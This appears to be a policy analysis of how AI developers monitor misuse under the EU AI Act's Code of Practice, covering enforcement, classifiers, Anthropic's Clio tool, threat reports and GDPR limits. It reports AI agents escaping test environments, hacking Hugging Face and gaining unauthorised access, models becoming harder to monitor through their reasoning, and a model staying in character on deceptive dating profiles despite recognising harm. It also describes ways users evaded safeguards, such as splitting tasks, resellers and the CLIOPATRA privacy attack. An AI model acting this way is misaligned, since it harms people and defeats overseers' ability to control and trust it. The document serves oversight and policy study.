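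The AI Office can also learn of gaps through its three reporting channels, whose uses 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai:

- **The complaint tool** is open to any person or organisation that suspects a breach within the AI Office's exclusive jurisdiction. A user could describe a harm that the developer had apparently overlooked, but would rarely know why.
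- **The channel for downstream providers** lets companies that build on a model complain about failings in areas such as documentation, copyright and cybersecurity. A software firm might reveal that it had reported misuse several times and never received a reply.
- **The whistleblower tool** offers confidentiality to people who work with AI providers. An employee could know that the company had shut down its forum monitoring to save money, or that nobody read the reports.

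The whistleblower tool seems the most likely of the three to expose a missing source, because people who know what the company decided and why can use it to report the omission. Whether employees do so depends largely on whether they trust the promise of confidentiality.

The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). An alert needs the support of a simple majority and must include reasons and the relevant facts. The experts will usually have better evidence about what a model can do than about how its developer monitors it.

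The Panel has another power that suits monitoring better. With the support of a third of its members, it can ask the Commission to request documents or information from a provider. It must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse. In principle, the Panel could use this power to find out why a provider had failed to notice a publicly reported jailbreak.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

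The AI Office has already asked about monitoring. After it sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers monitor the use of models after release, how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these requests, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

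Virkkunen confirmed the subject of the Commission's questions in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, listing "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission does not seem to have published the questions, so it is unclear whether it asked about particular sources, such as forums or user reports, or only about monitoring in general.

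The Commission's most serious inquiry so far concerns a different problem, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

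The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for Measure 3.5 because one of its example methods is monitoring hidden chains of thought. If these become less informative, a company may need to rely more on its other sources.

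Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. It had not announced a fine against any model provider by early December.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question about models that escape from testing, and lawyers have pointed to the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Much may therefore depend on whether the models involved were already on the market. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A decision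 on that point would do little to clarify which sources a company must monitor after release.

### Whether enforcement is too weak or the Code too demanding

Many critics doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people just before the office gained its powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide.

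Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have written an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, has called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

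In the Commission's defence, it began using its powers within weeks, and a small team can do more when it supervises only a few companies. It can also appoint independent experts for evaluations, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support them. These points answer the complaint about speed reasonably well, but they answer the complaint about verification less well. Evaluators can test a model without learning whether anyone at the company reads user reports. The threat of a fine for false answers discourages lying, but it does not help if a company overestimates its own monitoring.

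Other critics have objected that the rules ask too much. In November 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on the developers of such models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Meta later complained that the Code went beyond the Act.

The Code addresses part of this objection because companies can decline to sign it, and those that sign can choose most of their monitoring methods. EU lawmakers have also reduced the burden elsewhere. They postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

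The objection is stronger for small providers, which may have nobody free to justify each omission. The maximum fine is also higher relative to a small company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, €15 million is 30% of turnover, not 3%. The Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate, but a small company's lawyers would still have good reason to recommend more monitoring than it would otherwise do.

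## The developer's own usage data

A developer that runs its model as an online service handles every prompt and answer on its own servers. Its usage data includes these prompts and answers, account details and technical records. This data can reveal misuse that no user would report, such as a request for help with a pathogen.

Three of the Code's eleven example methods draw on usage data: privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs, records of breaches of the model's use restrictions, and monitoring of hidden chains of thought. The main difficulty is finding a few important conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones.

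### From logs to alarms

A log entry typically contains the text of a conversation and metadata such as the time, the account and the network address. Data protection law partly determines how long a company may keep it. Metadata can reveal misuse that the text does not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes using irregular patterns in metadata to find accounts that belong to unauthorised resellers, whose customers' conversations may look normal.

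No team could read millions of conversations a day, so developers first run classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a conversation is to break a particular rule. Some classifiers run during the conversation and can block an answer, while others flag the conversation for later review.

Anthropic staff have published some evidence on the errors such classifiers make. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the company's classifiers with a Claude model that rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Across groups of similar conversations, the two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together). Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless material, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also missed many translations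 of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of role-plays on sensitive themes. Because the comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, it could not detect mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million, or 100 a day, is a serious attempt at misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would produce 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers would find about one real attempt in every 1,050 flags.

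The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of conversations that are serious attempts, c is the proportion of those the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of other conversations it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the reviewers' workload depends far more on f than on c. Raising c from 95% to 100% would find five more attempts a day, while cutting f to a tenth of its value would remove about 90,000 false alarms.

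At five minutes per flag, the company would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. It can reduce this number by adding a second automated stage that examines only the flagged conversations. The table is based on the assumption that this stage passes on 90% of the real attempts it receives and 0.1% of the false alarms.

| | Serious attempts found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
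| After the first classifier | 95 | About 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| After the second stage | About 86 | About 100 | About 46% |

A dozen reviewers could now spend half an hour on each flag, but the company misses about 14 attempts a day instead of five.

This only works so well if the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. Both might, for example, flag the same harmless questions from students because they contain virology terms. If the second stage passed on 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, reviewers would receive about 10,000 of them a day. Two programs that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes, so it helps if the second stage also uses other information, such as the account's history.

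Looking at whole accounts also makes a weak classifier more useful. If it catches only 31% of the relevant conversations but a user has ten of them, it has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one, provided that the misses are independent. But false alarms add up too, and at a rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 innocent conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A single flag is therefore a poor reason to ban a heavy user, and a company would do better to look for a pattern of flags.

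### How Clio finds patterns across accounts

Some patterns are visible only across many accounts. Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built for Anthropic, is a well-documented way of finding them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for instance by naming the task that the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
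2. A second program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the descriptions that lie close together.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

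For ordinary research, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes summaries that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the resulting groups. They also tested accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can find misuse, since people who misuse a model often disguise what they are doing.

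Clio is cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations according to the 2024 paper. At that rate, the hypothetical service above could process a day's 100 million conversations for about $49,000.

Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its employees get no access to raw conversations through this kind of research. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The safety version therefore protects privacy mainly by restricting who can see the results. A signatory that cites a tool like Clio as "privacy-preserving" logging under the Code should specify which version it means.

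The safety version of Clio has found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also used Clio to look for kinds of misuse that its staff had not predicted. Classifiers are less suited to this because someone has to decide in advance what they should detect.

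Clio is much worse at finding rare events. One person asking for help with a biological weapon does not form a group, so Clio is better suited to detecting manipulation campaigns than lone attackers. Its designers also warn that it cannot establish a user's intent or prove that a type of misuse isn't happening.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it to study how people work with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The results varied with how the researchers worded their questions, and mistakes were hard to spot because nobody could check the underlying conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, but according to the appendix, none came from Team or Enterprise customers or from customers using the API, which lets other software send requests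 to the model directly. Such studies can therefore provide little information about how people use Claude inside other companies' products.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker who plants specially written conversations can sometimes get past the privacy protections and extract another user's private details from the summaries.

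### From an investigation to the risk assessment

Human investigators follow up leads from classifiers and Clio. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they review what a user did and how, and try to identify who is responsible where the evidence allows. Shared network addresses or identical prompt templates can lead them from one account to others. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and, where relevant, informs authorities or other companies.

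Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic did not automatically ban the accounts in a suspicious Clio group, because some could belong to innocent users. Bans also have a limited effect on determined users. In one of the 2026 cases, the operator of a banned platform regained access to Claude within days.

The developer can add each confirmed case of misuse to the record of breaches that the Code suggests as a monitoring method. Recording which model the person used, which safeguards failed and how much the model helped is more useful than just counting bans. The number of bans is a poor measure of risk because it can rise either when misuse increases or when detection improves.

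In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher in a country where Claude is not available spent weeks using it to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic found that its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. For the risk assessment, the case is reassuring about the safeguards on the stronger models, but it also shows that people with relevant expertise are looking for ways around them.

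Under the European Commission's text of the Code, signatories use such findings from monitoring when they identify risks and when they estimate the probability and severity of harm. Their safety margin must also allow for the possibility that users get around the safeguards. An investigator who discovers a new way to do this should therefore tell the people who assess systemic risk as well as the team that bans accounts. Anthropic reports that it adjusts how it identifies and assesses risks based on what it learns about use.

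### Watermarks and hidden reasoning

A log records what a model produced but not where the text or image went afterwards. Watermarks can help with this. They are patterns, usually invisible to people, that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. If a suspicious image appeared on social media, the developer could check whether its model had made it and then look for the matching conversation in its logs.

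Investigators can sometimes trace published text to a model without a watermark. Anthropic found a post on the X account of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched text from Claude exactly. Rewriting the text makes this comparison harder, and heavy rewriting can also weaken a watermark. Some people in Anthropic's cases asked Claude to make its writing sound less automated, and some removed metadata before passing files on. The lack of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a text or image did not come from a model.

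A model's chain of thought may show how it arrived at an answer. Developers often withhold this reasoning from outsiders, partly so that competitors cannot train models on it. In those cases, only the developer can monitor the full reasoning across ordinary use. This is especially relevant to loss of control because a model might, for example, reason about deceiving its user and then write an answer that looks normal.

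A model's reasoning can also expose misuse by people. Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play service, so the deception was not visible in the conversations. In a few sampled cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its answers. A program that searched the reasoning might have flagged misuse that a search of the answers alone would have missed.

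The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor frontier models. Worrying reasoning is still a good reason to investigate, but its absence is less reassuring than it used to be.

### What the 2026 threat reports found

Developers publish some of their investigations in threat reports, which are the most detailed public evidence of what developers can learn from usage data. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The cases involve cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model).

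OpenAI's recent reports focus on influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that produced posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The table compares these with some of Anthropic's cases.

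| Case | Scale | How the developer first noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | 29 accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | Internal investigation |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | One account | Tip from the investigative group INPACT |
| Political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | One account | Tip from OpenAI |
| Virus research through a reseller platform (Anthropic) | Dozens of researchers on the platform | A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application |
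| Software for a Russian drone swarm (Anthropic) | Nine accounts, eight of them used only for ordinary work | Internal investigation |
| Fake dating profiles (Anthropic) | More than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people contacted | Not stated |
| Distillation by Alibaba (Anthropic) | More than 151 million exchanges | Not stated |
| Posts on data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) | Two groups of accounts, number not stated | Not stated |
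| Supposed expert institute (OpenAI) | One group of accounts | Investigation of AI-generated social media posts |

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its report through its own work and the other two through outside tips. This suggests that usage data can uncover a good deal without outside help, but it does not show what share of operations a developer finds, because the count leaves out those that nobody noticed. "Internal investigation" is also vague, since the first clue could have been a classifier's alarm, a Clio group or something an analyst read in the news.

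OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the material published by their fake research centre seemed to be the original work of employees who did not know whom they were working for. A classifier that detected only propaganda could have missed much of this activity, although the internal reports were very useful to investigators.

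Google also released a threat tracker on illicit distillation earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic. Anthropic reports distillation by seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The dispute is partly commercial, but distillation also matters for safety because the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

Threat reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a large organisation. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

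Larger samples can also be selective. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights Anthropic's finding that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware. But Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. People who build malware over many sessions may leave more detail than those who ask a few questions, so the share among all banned accounts could be quite different.

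The published cases also omit most of the figures needed to judge a monitoring system, including the total number of alarms, the share that were false, and the usual time between the first misuse and its discovery. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except in one distillation case. Strong safeguards could explain this, but the company may also have missed some cases. The AI Office could ask for the missing figures in a request for information.

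### What usage data cannot show

The largest gap in usage data is for models with downloadable parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately without the developer receiving logs. A signatory that releases such a model can still monitor its own hosted version, but people who want to hide what they are doing have an obvious reason to avoid that version. The signatory therefore has to rely much more on outside sources.

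Downloadable models also make other developers' account bans less effective. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Mali, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models. Banning the consultant stopped further design work with Claude but had no effect on the platform.

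**Resold and stolen access** can mislead a developer about who is using its model. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses to a reseller account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a hacktivist who attacked European political organisations spent a month using stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so the attacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. Account history usually helps filter out false alarms, but here it could make an attacker look like an established customer.

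Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still check a request while the model is processing it, but investigators cannot later read the conversation. The reseller platform for virus researchers used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

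Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero-data-retention agreements, so ending them all would have serious drawbacks. Anthropic argues that safe access to its most advanced biological capabilities requires at least some data retention and checks on who the users are. A developer could keep offering zero retention for most uses but not for those capabilities. If it offers zero retention for every use, it needs another source of information about customers with these agreements.

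Misuse can also be spread over several conversations or accounts. An Iranian malware developer divided projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work came in small pieces. Linking accounts can help, as long as all the evidence is on one company's servers.

A developer's own usage data often doesn't show the whole of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different AI models at different stages. One platform for virus researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see the platform's code and the competitor could see the requests, but neither would necessarily understand the whole operation unless they exchanged information.

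Finally, usage data contain little information about what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of influence operations once they go live. In a Malaysian case, the operator's own software recorded millions of views and other reactions, which Anthropic could not verify. In Yemen, a group that had used Claude to develop guidance software test-fired a rocket. Anthropic learned of the apparent failure because the group returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. If the rocket had worked, the group might have had no reason to mention the test.

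## What EU data protection law allows in usage monitoring

The Code gives signatories no exemption from other EU law. Signatories recognise in the fourth recital of the European Commission's text that other Union laws complement the Code, and the logging method in Measure 3.5 is "privacy-preserving" logging. The most important of these other laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies under Article 2 of the AI Act. It governs the use of any information about an identifiable person, which normally includes a prompt linked to an account, even if the prompt contains no name.

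A company can usually log consumer conversations for a short time, scan them automatically and let staff read the suspicious ones. It is much less clear how long the company may keep what it finds, or how far it may monitor business customers. The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is lower, at 3% or €15 million, so a cautious lawyer may worry more about logging too much than too little.

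There is no official guidance on this exact question yet. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, are preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported in June that the final version could come by the end of the year, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December. The closest guidance so far concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also requires companies to manage risks on their services.

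### Legal obligation or legitimate interests

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor basis for safety monitoring because someone planning an attack could refuse or withdraw it. The realistic options are legal obligation and legitimate interests.

A company can rely on legal obligation as its legal basis if it needs the data to comply with a duty in EU or national law. Signing the Code does not create such a duty, because the commitment is voluntary. The duty would have to come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers to assess systemic risks and keep track of serious incidents but does not mention logs. *DSA and GDPR*, a commentary by the Polish consultancy ODO 24, explains that a duty used as a legal basis should be clear, precise and predictable.

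A broadly worded legal duty may still provide a legal basis for processing personal data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), Article 28 of the DSA can provide one, although it only requires online platforms to take appropriate measures to protect minors. The platform must demonstrate that its processing is necessary and proportionate. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) interpreted the draft guidelines as also covering risk assessments by very large platforms. These resemble the assessments under Article 55 of the AI Act.

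Under the same guidelines, however, platforms should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone. By analogy, Article 55 might support checks for dangerous requests but not a permanent archive of everyone's conversations.

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) also favours a narrow reading of Article 55. In that case, the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on practically everyone's telephone and internet communications for between six months and two years. If Article 55 required blanket logging, it would invite a similar challenge. The article expressly requires documentation of actual serious incidents, so it is a fairly strong basis for that, but a weak one for storing every conversation in case it matters later.

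Legitimate interests are therefore the more natural basis for routine monitoring. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), whose final version is dated 10 November, set out three conditions for relying on this basis. A company has to assess all three and document the result before it starts monitoring.

To rely on a legitimate interest, a developer must show that the interest is lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB listed better threat detection as a possible example. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on a general interest in helping the police prevent and prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. A developer would do better to cite the safety of its own service and its duties under the AI Act.

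Under the necessity test, the company cannot use this basis if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. One such method might be to scan each conversation as it happens and store nothing. That would catch an openly dangerous request but miss a project that someone had split into ten harmless-looking questions over two weeks. This is a good argument for keeping a short log, but not for letting any employee browse it.

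Under the balancing test, users' interests must not override the company's. Relevant factors include the effect on users, what they can reasonably expect, and any safeguards. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so their interests are considerable. A clear notice and strict limits on staff access strengthen the company's case, but a notice alone does not make unlimited monitoring reasonable.

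The legal basis also affects users' right to object. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Preventing a biological attack should be compelling enough, but studying general usage trends may not be. Users have no right to object to processing that a legal obligation requires.

National decisions on chatbots have so far dealt mainly with matters other than monitoring, such as training data and the protection of children. But in 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for its processing of personal data. A signatory should therefore name a legal basis for safety monitoring separately from those for running and improving its product.

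A developer that scans millions of conversations for systemic risks will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to the people concerned. The EDPB considers one likely to be mandatory when very large platforms identify systemic risks on their services, and Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) lists voluntary investigations among the high-risk situations that call for one.

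### How long the company may keep the data

Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a fixed number of days, so different data can have different time limits.

The Court of Justice has shown that it will examine retention periods closely. In December 2023, it ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA could not keep records of people's debt relief for three years when the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. A company that chooses to keep its safety records for two years should be able to explain why one year would not be enough.

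A company that keeps data for safety cannot automatically use them for other purposes. Using a flagged conversation to improve a misuse classifier is close to the original purpose, but training the next chatbot on it is much further from that purpose, and the company would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find another legal justification.

Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories keep relevant documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, without prejudice to other applicable EU law. This supports keeping incident files for that long, but not archiving ordinary conversations for five years.

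#### Codes instead of names

Companies can reduce the intrusion by pseudonymising data, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. The Court of Justice clarified its legal effect in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). An EU banking authority had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte but kept the key that linked each comment to the person who wrote it. The Court held that pseudonymised data might not be personal for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone, but they remain personal for whoever holds the key.

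A developer can usually link its own logs to individual users. The safety version of Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations, lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts, so its output remains personal data for Anthropic. Broad statistics about thousands of users may be anonymous, in which case the company can keep them indefinitely. The CLIOPATRA attack extracted private details from a local copy of Clio, which is a reason to test whether such statistics are anonymous before treating them as such.

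### Sensitive data, suspected crimes and account bans

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. This complicates the processing of any chatbot log, because the Court held in the *Meta* case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

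None of the exceptions fits safety monitoring well. Explicit consent has the weakness already described, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law with specific safeguards. The AI Act provides such a basis for detecting bias in high-risk systems but not for detecting misuse of general-purpose models.

A company could argue that it collects sensitive data only incidentally and cannot prevent users from typing it. The Court accepted a related argument for search engines in 2019, when it held that they must comply with the prohibition on processing such data within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. But the EDPB is cautious about extending this reasoning. According to Europrivacy (2026), it stressed in draft guidelines on web scraping that there is no general exemption from Article 9 and that each case needs its own assessment. It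 is therefore uncertain whether a chatbot provider could rely on this argument, though filtering out sensitive details irrelevant to safety would strengthen its position.

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law allows it. The Court of Justice has held that this restriction covers information about criminal proceedings even if nobody is convicted. It is less clear whether it covers a company's own suspicions. A record that a user broke the rule against biological misuse is easier to defend than one that calls the user a suspected terrorist, but careful wording won't help much if the record amounts to an accusation of a crime.

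#### Bans without human review

Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to a tool might have such an effect on a freelance programmer whose income depends on it, but probably not on someone who uses a free account for recipes.

In its draft DSA guidance, the EDPB advised platforms to avoid automated decisions with legal effects when they investigate illegal content on their own initiative, as Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports. The EDPB's practical reason, according to BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens* (2025), is that even a low error rate produces many wrongly suspended accounts on a large platform.

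A company can block a dangerous answer immediately and have a person decide whether to impose a permanent ban. That person needs the time and authority to overrule the classifier. In another SCHUFA case, the Court treated an automated credit score as itself a decision where a lender drew strongly on it, so a ban may still fall under Article 22 GDPR if the reviewer approves every flag in ten seconds.

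### Why business customers are different

When someone uses a consumer chatbot, the developer usually decides why and how to process the conversation, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. When a hospital uses the same model through a software firm, the hospital is normally the controller. The software firm and the developer are then "processors", which may handle the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

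When a developer processes patients' data for a hospital and also uses it to monitor for systemic risk, the monitoring mainly serves the developer's own purpose. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that starts to determine the purposes of processing becomes a controller for that processing. The developer then needs its own legal basis, and the hospital needs a justification for letting the developer use patients' data in this way.

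The contract can provide this footing in two ways. It can instruct the developer to scan for abuse on the customer's behalf, which works well for protecting the customer's account but less well for research into systemic risk. It can instead make the developer a separate controller for a narrow safety purpose. A developer might also argue that Article 55 requires the monitoring, but the article's open wording is a problem for that argument.

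The balancing of interests is also harder than for a consumer service. A patient whose records pass through a summarising tool may never have heard of the developer and is unlikely to expect its staff to read them. Doctors and lawyers also have duties of professional secrecy. A reasonable compromise is to scan business customers' traffic automatically, store only the alerts, and let the customer investigate first unless the danger is urgent. The developer would see less than on its own chatbot and would depend more on what its customers report.

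### Private communications and transfers abroad

The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps as well as telephone networks. It probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation, because the legal definition of a messaging service concerns exchanges between people, whereas a chatbot user's messages go to the provider itself. The directive may apply if an assistant reads a user's email or joins a group chat, because these contain other people's messages.

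The Directive also restricts access to information on a user's device. A developer that wants to use device identifiers to recognise someone it has banned therefore normally needs consent, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that EU governments want more exceptions, including one for the security of the user's device. That exception would not obviously help a developer protect its own service.

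Many investigators work in the United States, and sending them European users' data usually requires further legal protection. American companies can rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework if they have joined it, or on standard contractual clauses. The EU's General Court upheld the Framework in September 2025, and the claimant then appealed. Transfers to China are much harder to justify. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner found DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google. A company can limit transfers by reviewing European users' flagged activity in Europe and sending abroad only what a particular investigation needs.

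### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would have recognised legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. Other proposals would have narrowed the definition of personal data and changed Article 22. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

National governments removed much of the proposal while negotiating it in the Council of the EU. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The Council settled its position on 21 October and, according to White, kept the existing definition. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this position would allow AI training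 on the basis of legitimate interests under the existing Article 6, with a right to object.

Industry groups complained in September 2026 that the Council had moved the recognition of legitimate interests into a recital, which gives businesses less certainty than an article (Snażyk, Jabůrková, Vasile and colleagues, 2026, *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*). They also pointed out that a planned exception for incidental sensitive data excluded anything that users provide to a model in operation. If the final law keeps that exclusion, the exception will help companies that train models but not those that search prompts for misuse.

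The European Parliament still has to adopt its position before negotiations with the Council can begin, and Rudl expects this in February. Its political camps still disagreed widely in October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Signatories therefore have to plan their monitoring around the current GDPR.

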